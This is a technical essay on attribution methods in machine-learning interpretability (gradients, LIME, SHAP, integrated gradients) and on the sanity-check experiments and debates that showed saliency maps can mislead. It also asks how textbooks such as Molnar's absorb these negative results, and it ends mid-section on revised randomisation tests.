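# How interpretability textbooks absorb negative results on attribution methods

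## Attribution methods and the first books that taught them, 2016–2018

Machine-learning models often predict well without giving a reason that a person could follow. A neural network may combine millions of numerical weights, and a random forest may average a thousand decision trees. Either one returns only a number, such as the probability that a patient has flu. Interpretability research looks for ways to make such models understandable, and attribution methods are among its most popular tools. An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented the method LIME with an example in which sneezing and headache count towards a flu diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Attributions are post-hoc explanations, which means that someone computes them after training without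 changing the model.

Researchers published most of the well-known attribution methods between 2013 and 2017. From 2017 on, others published negative results about them, meaning experiments or proofs showing that a method does not do what people use it for. Textbook authors had already begun teaching the methods and had to decide how to cover these results.

### One prediction, two rankings

The linear model $f(x_1,x_2)=10x_1+x_2$ outputs $1+5=6$ at the point $x_1=0.1$, $x_2=5$. A small change in $x_1$ moves the output ten times as far as the same change in $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks higher by sensitivity. But $x_2$ ranks higher by contribution, because it adds 5 to the total and $x_1$ adds 1. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things, and readers can't tell from a bar chart of the scores which one it shows.

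Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to show that slope scores and product scores (slope times input) can rank inputs differently. Their model predicts capital in ten years as $1.05x_1+10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The second investment has the larger slope, so it is the better place for the next dollar, but the first has the larger product and accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. (The paper prints the second product as 1,000 instead of 10,000, which does not fit its own total.) Ancona and colleagues call slope scores "local" and product scores "global", which is confusing because much of the literature uses "local" for any explanation of a single prediction.

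The contributions 1 and 5 also depend on the baseline, the reference input used for comparison, which here is $(0,0)$, where the output is 0. If an analyst instead uses the average values in the data as the baseline, and these are $(0.3, 5)$, then $x_1$ scores $10\times(0.1-0.3)=-2$ and $x_2$ scores 0. The score for $x_2$, which was five sixths of the prediction under the first baseline, is now zero, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

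With either baseline, the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline value ($6-0$ in one case, $6-8$ in the other). This property is called completeness. Another property, linearity, means that the attribution for a sum of two models equals the sum of their attributions. The impossibility proofs of the 2020s would start from these two seemingly harmless properties.

### The gradient recipes

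The oldest method in the group is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear image classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. They extended this to a convolutional network, the standard type for images, by approximating the network near one image with a linear function. A pixel's score is $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$, which measures how fast the score $S_c$ for class $c$ changes with that pixel. A heat map of these scores over the image is called a saliency map. In the linear example, the plain gradient gives 10 and 1.

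Gradient times input multiplies the signed slope by the feature's value, $x_i\cdot\partial f/\partial x_i$, which gives 1 and 5 in the example. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, and report that it improves saliency maps substantially. Ancona and colleagues were less sure about the improvement because, although the product often looks sharper, it was unclear how much of the sharpness came from the original photograph.

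Both recipes fail where a function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-variable network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for a prediction that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

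$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

For the flat function with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. This equals the total change in output, as completeness requires. For a linear model, the slope is constant, so the method reduces to gradient times input.

Guided Backpropagation changes the rule for sending a signal back through the network. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, let the signal pass a ReLU unit only if the unit's input was positive on the way forward and the signal itself is positive on the way back:

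$$R_{\text{below}}=\mathbf{1}[\text{input}>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}}>0]\cdot R_{\text{above}} .$$

Guided Backpropagation removes everything that lowers the activation of the unit under study, which leaves clean, sharp pictures. Springenberg and colleagues noted in a figure caption that the procedure does not compute a true gradient, so the pictures have no exact link to the function. On a linear model, which has no ReLU units, Guided Backpropagation gives the plain gradient.

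*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that works at a coarser scale. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weights each by $\alpha_k$, the gradient of the class score averaged over that map, and keeps the positive part of the sum, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k)$. The result is a blurred patch over the region that raised the class score. The method can't be applied to the two-feature example, which has no convolutional layer.

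Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 contest, with 46.4% error against the winner's 29.9%, though their network had never seen a location label. Springenberg and colleagues pointed to the sharper images their method produced. The Grad-CAM study came closer to testing the explanation itself, since untrained people could use its pictures to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions. None of this evidence establishes that a map would change if someone scrambled the network's weights, a kind of test that several saliency maps later failed.

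### LIME, Shapley values and SHAP

LIME needs no gradient and no access to the model's inside. It describes an input by a list of parts that are present, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes altered copies by removing random parts (a removed patch turns grey), asks the model for a prediction on each copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the answers. The fit minimises

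$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $z'$ lists the parts that remain in the copy $z$, $D$ measures the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls as it moves away. $\Omega$ limits the number of features in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

In the two-feature example, with 0 standing for absence, the four possible copies give outputs 0, 1, 5 and 6. The linear function $1\cdot z'_1+5\cdot z'_2$ fits all four exactly, so LIME returns 1 and 5 however the copies are weighted. A variant that fits a linear function to small changes in the raw values would return 10 and 1. The choice of representation therefore determines which of the two questions LIME answers.

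The case for LIME was strong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed, as accuracy alone could not, that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

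Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it jointly. The features become the players and the prediction becomes the payout. If $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. This is the average change that feature $i$ causes when the features arrive one by one, over all possible orders of arrival. In the example, with baseline 0, the order makes no difference and the scores are again 1 and 5.

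The formula does not specify how to compute a prediction when only some feature values are known. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the known values, and called the result SHAP. They proved that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the scores sum to the prediction, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. The theorem holds for a given way of treating absent features, so two analysts who treat them differently can both compute exact Shapley values and get different scores.

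Their practical algorithm, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with other weights. A copy that keeps $|z'|$ of $M$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)} .$$

With ten features, a copy that keeps one weighs 0.1 and a copy that keeps five weighs about 0.0014, a factor of 70. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original, whereas these are largest for copies that keep almost nothing or almost everything. For linear models with independent features Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut, the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the calculation that produced $-2$ and 0 above. (They print the model's intercept as the starting value. The scores add up to the prediction only if the starting value is the average prediction.)

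| Method on $10x_1+x_2$ at $(0.1, 5)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| LIME, features switched off to 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| SHAP, average input $(0.3, 5)$ | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The methods in the middle rows agree because the models are linear, as Ancona and colleagues proved for the methods they compared. That agreement no longer holds when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while Shapley's averaging gives each feature half. Both sets of scores are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one over the other "seems somewhat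 subjective".

### Cautions already in print

By 2017 the original papers already contained a fair number of warnings, some from the methods' inventors. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that LIME cannot explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no single patch carries the tone. They added that where the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. They were more confident about stability, calling LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because perturbed copies far from the input get low weight. But a LIME explanation still depends on a random draw, so two runs on the same input can fit different lines. Weighting does not remove that variation, and someone still has to choose the width $\sigma$. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights are heuristic, so its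 scores can fail to sum to the prediction or can violate consistency, with "unintuitive behavior in certain circumstances".

Another warning concerned off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike any the model would meet in real data. Examples include a photograph with grey holes and a loan applicant aged 19 with thirty years of employment. An algorithm can produce the second when it fills in absent features as if they were independent of the rest. Lundberg and Lee listed independence as an optional assumption that simplifies the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that the Shapley calculation evaluates the model on mixtures of input and baseline, some perhaps very different from the training data, and speculated in a remark that this "could lead to attribution artifacts". A few years later, attacks on LIME and SHAP exploited the methods' reliance on off-distribution inputs.

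Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared gives scores that, for groups of features of every size, add up to the drop in output when the group is removed, unless the model behaves linearly. For the minimum function at $(1,3)$, the output falls by 1 whether someone removes $x_1$, $x_2$, or both. Each feature would need a score of 1, but the two scores would also have to sum to 1. This result, public in November 2017, applies to any method that gives one number per feature.

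Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer new sets of axioms that uniquely characterize the method.

The best-known cautions of the period concerned terminology. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, June 2016) called the task of interpretation "underspecified" and complained that many papers proclaim their models interpretable without further explanation. It separated transparency from post-hoc explanation, which *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) summarises as the difference between asking how a model works and asking what else can be learned from it.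 *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim) followed in February 2017. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a lack of consensus and rigour about the field's definition, aims and practices motivated both papers.

These two papers make a different criticism from the negative results. If nobody has said what purpose an explanation serves, nobody can show that LIME fails to serve it. A textbook author can therefore accept Lipton's argument entirely, include it in the opening chapter on what interpretability means, and leave the chapter on LIME unchanged.

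### The first teaching texts

Christoph Molnar, a statistician then working in clinical research, wanted to learn about interpretable machine learning but found only research papers and a few blog posts. "No books, no tutorials, no overview papers, nothing," Molnar recalls in a preface from the time of his book's second edition. He decided to write the book he had been looking for. The Ecosyste.ms entry for *Interpretable Machine Learning* dates the book's public source repository to 22 March 2017, the month the integrated-gradients paper came out and two months before SHAP. Molnar was therefore writing the book while researchers were still developing some of the methods it covers.

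The other early text is *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, a short book by Patrick Hall and Navdeep Gill that O'Reilly published in 2018. It came out in fixed editions, so it is easier to date than Molnar's.

Molnar's preface describes the template that most of his chapters follow. Each of these chapters covers one method, starting with a summary and an explanation without formulas, followed by the theory, an application to real data, advantages and disadvantages, and software. The *Introduction* to the third edition of 2025 gives the same sequence in nearly the same words, except that it calls the advantages and disadvantages "pros and cons". Molnar says he included the criticism on purpose. He writes that the book "is not an advertisement for the methods" and should help readers decide whether a method suits their project.

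This is a good template, and more candid than most software documentation, but it lets authors treat negative results as caveats. When a paper shows that an attribution method misleads, the book's author can add a paragraph under "Disadvantages" and leave the intuition, theory and worked example unchanged. The finding then appears after the chapter has taught the method, in a list that may also include lesser drawbacks such as slowness. A reader choosing a tool can weigh slowness against convenience. Evidence that the scores do not depend on the model would seem to rule the method out, but the format gives it the same few lines.

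The template has trouble, too, with results that belong to no single method. Molnar calls the book a reference work and tells readers that they need not go through it from cover to cover. A proof about every method that gives one number per feature would have to appear in each chapter, or in a general chapter that someone looking up SHAP may never open. (He does recommend that newcomers begin with the general chapters.)

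One could defend presenting a method's failures as caveats. Students have to understand a method before its failure means anything to them, and a caveat in the right chapter reaches the person about to use the tool. An author could instead make the failure a central lesson, so that it organises the chapter, exercise or course and students learn the method through it. The template allows this, but it takes much more work because the author would have to rebuild the chapter instead of adding to it.

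### What to ask of a textbook

The later texts can be compared by whether they include the result, whether they present it as a caveat or a central lesson, whether they state it correctly, and when it first appeared.

Presence is the easiest to check, but a citation alone is weak evidence, since an author can cite a critical paper for its definition of the method without mentioning the criticism. Checking accuracy takes more work because it means going back to the original and sometimes recomputing, as the misprint in the investment example shows. Most negative results hold under particular conditions, such as a certain baseline, certain layers or a certain kind of model, and these are often lost in a one-line caveat. "SHAP can be fooled" may overstate a result about one way of sampling, and "LIME has some limitations" may understate a proof.

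The answer to the last question gives the delay between a result's first public version and its first appearance in a given teaching text. The first public version, usually a preprint, is the fair starting point because a textbook author could have read it the day it appeared.

The end point of the delay is harder to fix for a book like Molnar's. He revises the source files online, and for some chapters the web version carried a notice that the e-book and print versions would follow. A passage therefore has two dates, the day it entered the online text and the year of the first numbered edition that contains it. The history of the source files can supply the first, often to the day, and the title page supplies the second. Suppose a result became public in June 2020, entered the web version in December 2020 and reached print in December 2022. The delay would be six months for website readers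 and thirty for print readers.

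## Tests that saliency maps failed, 2017–2018, and the dispute over those tests

Between October 2017 and October 2018, three groups of researchers published experiments in which saliency maps behaved in ways an explanation should not. One group added a constant to every input, another altered photographs by amounts too small to see, and the third replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers. The experiments tested different properties, so "saliency maps are unreliable" is too broad a summary of the results. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, passed the constant-shift test but did very badly on the random-weights test.

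### A constant added to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that differ only in the encoding of their inputs. Each unit in a network's first layer computes $z=w^\top x+b$ before its ReLU. If every input moves by a constant vector $m$, a change in the bias $b$ can cancel the move:

$$w^\top(x+m)+(b-w^\top m)=w^\top x+b .$$

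All later layers then receive the same numbers as before. The two networks have the same weights, predictions and gradients, so Kindermans and colleagues argued that they should also get the same saliency map. They called this requirement input invariance.

Adding a constant to an input can reverse how gradient times input ranks the features, even when the model's predictions and slopes stay the same. For the model $10x_1+x_2$ at $(0.1,5)$, the method assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 5 to $x_2$. If we add 1 to every value of $x_1$ and subtract 10 from the output to compensate, the model becomes $10u_1+u_2-10$, where $u_1=x_1+1$ and $u_2=x_2$. At $(1.1,5)$ it still predicts 6 and has slopes 10 and 1, but the attributions are now 11 and 5.

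For the experiment, Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second network received the same digits shifted by −1, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. Both reached 98.3% accuracy. The results were as follows:

- The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet (a method that looks for the input pattern that drives a neuron) gave identical maps for the two networks.
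- Gradient times input gave different maps. So did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, and so did Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution.
- Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gave identical maps, because "black" means the lowest pixel value in the data and that value moved from 0 to −1 along with everything else. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, was also unaffected.
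- SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input, changed or stayed the same according to the method underneath it.

When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to the input instead of a uniform shift, integrated gradients changed with the black baseline too, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat map. They then solved for a shift that would make gradient times input reproduce a hand-drawn cat, limiting the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared as the explanation of the digit under gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline. Of the methods compared, only PatternAttribution did not show the cat.

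How much this counts against integrated gradients depends on who is responsible for the baseline. If the baseline shifts by the same vector as the data, whether that vector is the checkerboard or the cat, the formula returns exactly the original map. In the two-feature example, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ returns the scores to 1 and 5. The cat appears when the baseline stays fixed while the encoding moves. That is still a practical problem, because zero looks like a neutral default but its meaning depends on how someone prepared the data. Kindermans and colleagues conceded that normalising the data would undo the shifts they used, but not every possible transformation. They also pointed out that anybody would notice a cat on top of a digit, but nobody could spot the same manipulation by eye in a model for audio or text.

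Kindermans and colleagues report that all the attribution methods they considered had points of failure, but they use that term only for methods with completeness. A textbook that repeats the claim while using "attribution methods" in the wider sense, which includes the plain gradient, would be wrong.

### The same label and a different map

A month earlier, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had gone after individual images. Researchers already knew that tiny, deliberate changes to a photograph can make a network mislabel it. Ghorbani and colleagues looked for tiny changes that leave the label alone and alter the saliency map. Formally, they searched for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

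$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon \text{ and an unchanged label},$$

where $I$ is the map, $D$ measures how different two maps are, and $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel may move.

The search takes 300 small steps. In one version, each step lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest at the start. In another, it pushes the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position, and in a third it raises the scores inside a region the attacker has chosen. The attacker then keeps the most altered map among the images whose label has not changed. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and doesn't show which small changes to the image would alter the map. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute for ReLU during the search, then tested the resulting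 images on the original network.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested its attacks on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, using a pre-trained network called SqueezeNet. The maps came from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that scores changes in activation relative to a reference input. The control moved each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. With $\epsilon=8$ (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255), even these random changes left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. In one example the label stayed "trailer truck" while the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

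The overlap figure can overstate how much a map appears to change, because a map can swap most of its top thousand pixels for their neighbours and look much the same. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, and that the distance the centre of mass moved tracked people's impression of change better than overlap did.

They traced the fragility to curvature and to the number of inputs. For a single unit $S=g(w^\top x)$ the gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and a small change $\delta$ alters each of its entries by the relative amount

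$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)} .$$

An attacker who chooses $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes $w^\top\delta$ equal to $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is $\epsilon\sqrt n$ if $w$ has length 1 and $n$ entries of equal size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, $\sqrt n$ is about 55; for a 224 by 224 colour photograph it is about 388. This fits the experiments, in which CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet ones. But the formula doesn't explain how an attack changes the ranking of the pixels. With a single unit, all the scores change by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A new ranking needs several units whose slopes change by different amounts, and real networks have many such units.

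Ghorbani and colleagues wrote that the vulnerability of the maps "does not imply that the interpretation methods are broken". A plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact point, both before and after the attack. The sensitivity itself changes abruptly between nearby points. This is little comfort to a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy, but it makes the finding mostly one about networks, and a textbook that lists it as a defect of a particular method misclassifies it.

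### Random weights and shuffled labels

The third experiment became the best known. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a model, produces output that looks much like some saliency maps. Looking right is therefore no evidence that a map describes a model, so they proposed two randomisation tests.

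The model parameter test replaces learned weights with random ones and compares the new map with the old. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. In the independent version, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in the others. If a method reflects what the network learned, the new map should be very different from the old one.

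In the data test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a fresh copy of the network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network then does no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues compare this with assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it cannot have explained anything about the link between scan and diagnosis.

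The models for the parameter test were Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet and re-initialised in 17 stages, and two smaller ones, a convolutional network and a plain multi-layer network. Adebayo and colleagues trained the smaller two on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothes, and used these two datasets for the shuffled labels as well. They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

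- Spearman rank correlation of the scores, which compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest score.
- The same correlation after taking absolute values, so that strongly negative and strongly positive pixels count alike.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, a summary of the edge directions in each part of an image.

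To calibrate these measures they compared real maps with random noise over 50 images, and all four came out close to zero.

Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps did not change on any of the networks or datasets, however much of the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. On a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for trained weights and entirely random ones. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. When networks were trained on shuffled labels, the gradient maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM patches broke up.

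Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but on the SSIM chart for Inception v3 its maps are among the least changed, together with those of the two methods that failed. Perhaps this is because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse blobs to begin with.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps kept the outline of the photographed bird even after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the rank correlation with absolute values stayed high. Without absolute values, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues did not classify these methods as passing or failing, and described a gap between how similar the maps looked and how similar their rankings were.

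### Why an outline survives

A strip of six pixels is enough to reproduce the effect. Let the image be $x=(0,0,1,1,0,0)$, a white stroke on a black background, and let the model be linear with trained weights $w=(5,-3,2,-1,4,-6)$. Now replace the weights with the random draw $v=(-4,6,-1,3,5,-2)$. Gradient times input gives

$$x\odot w=(0,0,2,-1,0,0),\qquad x\odot v=(0,0,-1,3,0,0),$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Both maps are blank on the background and coloured on the stroke, because zero times any weight is zero. With absolute values the rank correlation between them is 0.92. With signs it is −1, since this draw happened to swap the signs of the two stroke pixels, and another draw could as easily have given +1. The plain gradients $w$ and $v$ have a rank correlation of 0.09 in absolute value, so the plain gradient passes.

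Nothing in the surviving outline comes from the model. It is the photograph showing through. Adebayo and colleagues did a larger version of this exercise by multiplying images by random vectors, and concluded that the input dominates the product, above all when much of the input is zero, as in MNIST. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also multiplies by the input, so it has the same weakness. (Their formula for integrated gradients on a linear model contains a stray factor of one half, which does not affect the argument.)

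The strip also connects this test with the constant shift. Kindermans and colleagues encoded images from −1 to 0, and encoding the strip this way changes $x$ to $(-1,-1,0,0,-1,-1)$. Gradient times input for the trained model is then $(-5,3,0,0,-4,6)$, which highlights the background and is zero on the stroke.

Guided Backpropagation needs a different explanation because it does not multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues cite Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), who argue on theoretical grounds that dropping negative signals makes the method partially reconstruct the input image, whether the weights are trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues themselves analyze a network with a single $3\times3$ filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the map traces edges whatever the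 filter has learned.

The two tests with clear results divide the methods quite differently, partly because a good map should stay the same in the first test but change in the second.

| Method | Map stays the same under a constant shift | Map changes under random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | No | Signs do, outline does not |
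| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | No | Signs do, outline does not |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Yes, but not under a checkerboard | Not compared separately |
| Grad-CAM | Not tested | Yes, except on SSIM |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Not tested | No |

### The objection from the task

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, wrote the first reply, which answered a shorter paper that Adebayo and colleagues had circulated earlier in 2018. The reply shows that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if one compares signed scores. The October paper reports both the signed and the absolute correlation, and the two sides now more or less agree on the numbers, but they disagree about whether a person looking at a heat map sees the signs.

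Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a sound method can produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks because of the images used in the test. An MNIST image contains only one digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights that digit. An untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, since random convolutional networks are known to pick up a fair amount of image structure, and its correct map would then highlight the digit too. The similarity between the two maps would not be evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they show one centred object that matches the label.

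They put this in the language of causal graphs. The task determines which images the experimenter uses and also what the trained network learns, so it can create a similarity between maps that has nothing to do with the method. The remedy is to compare trained and random networks over several tasks, including artificial ones:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one. With a single natural task this reduces to the 2018 test.

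Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which they knew what a correct map should look like. In one, they erased the bottom half of MNIST digits with probability one half and trained a network to tell whether an image was whole. In another, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group that included espresso and banana and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone, and made the label depend only on the first group. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 0.77. On an espresso next to a baboon, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network and both halves for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods pass by this criterion and it gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

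This refutes the blanket claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. The original finding still holds for the original tasks, which are close to the common uses of saliency maps. Someone who uses Guided Backpropagation to explain an ordinary photo classifier still gets a picture that a random network would also have produced. The new evidence also consists mainly of example maps that readers judge by eye, though this is less risky than usual because the correct answers are known. The modified test is also easy to pass, since a method's map only has to change on some task. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the check, done carefully, may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

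### The objection from noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between occlusion and randomisation tests of saliency maps. An occlusion test blurs the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three standard networks, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at occlusion. The randomisation test reversed this order. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, as Sundararajan and Taly did, but their argument can be checked on its own.

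Part of it concerns the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Take variances of 0.04 and $C_2=0.0009$, a usual value for images scaled from 0 to 1. If the maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.51. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is 0.01. Since low similarity counts as success, a random-number generator gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so Binder and colleagues argue that part of the gradient's good result comes from its noisiness and that the test cannot separate the two.

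The other part concerns the order of randomisation. Randomising from the output down leaves the lower layers unchanged at first. If those layers do not respond to a patch of smooth lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank whether the upper layers are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. By a theorem in the paper, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip over layers, randomising one late layer changed the outputs so little that they were still clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should hardly change there, and a method could improve its test score only by becoming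 less faithful.

Binder and colleagues do not reject the principle that maps should depend on the weights. They would use the test only to decide whether a method passes, never to rank two methods that both pass. In the abstract of the version presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, they warned against treating the test as a "primary" criterion, where the preprint had said that people often take it as the "sole" one.

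The critics' weakest objection is that nobody deploys a network with random weights, so it is unclear what practical property the test measures. Adebayo and colleagues had debugging in mind. A saliency map that would look the same with any weights can't help a developer find a fault in them. The argument about lower layers also fails to defend Guided Backpropagation in the bone-age example, because every weight in that network was random.

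Occlusion is not a reliable reference point either. Binder and colleagues grant that it feeds the network partly implausible images and that different ways of blurring give different measurements. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) had already tested the metrics that researchers use to score saliency maps, mostly by altering highly ranked pixels and measuring the change in the prediction. Tomsett and colleagues found that researchers calculate these metrics inconsistently, that the differences affect the results, and that the scores can be statistically unreliable from one image to the next, so a ranking of methods may not be trustworthy. Binder and colleagues' evidence against the randomisation test is a ranking by occlusion, so these findings weaken it, though they do not bear on whether Guided Backpropagation survives random weights. An author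 who cites Tomsett and colleagues for the claim that saliency maps ignore the model has confused two papers with nearly the same name.

### Revised tests, and the test as people still use it

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT) in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Two of them, Weber and Lapuschkin, had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues. They propose two variants of the test. Smooth MPRT averages over noisy samples to reduce the advantage that noisy methods have. Efficient MPRT randomises all the parameters at once and measures whether the map becomes more complex, rather than comparing two maps directly. It assumes that a trained network's map has some order, which randomisation should destroy.

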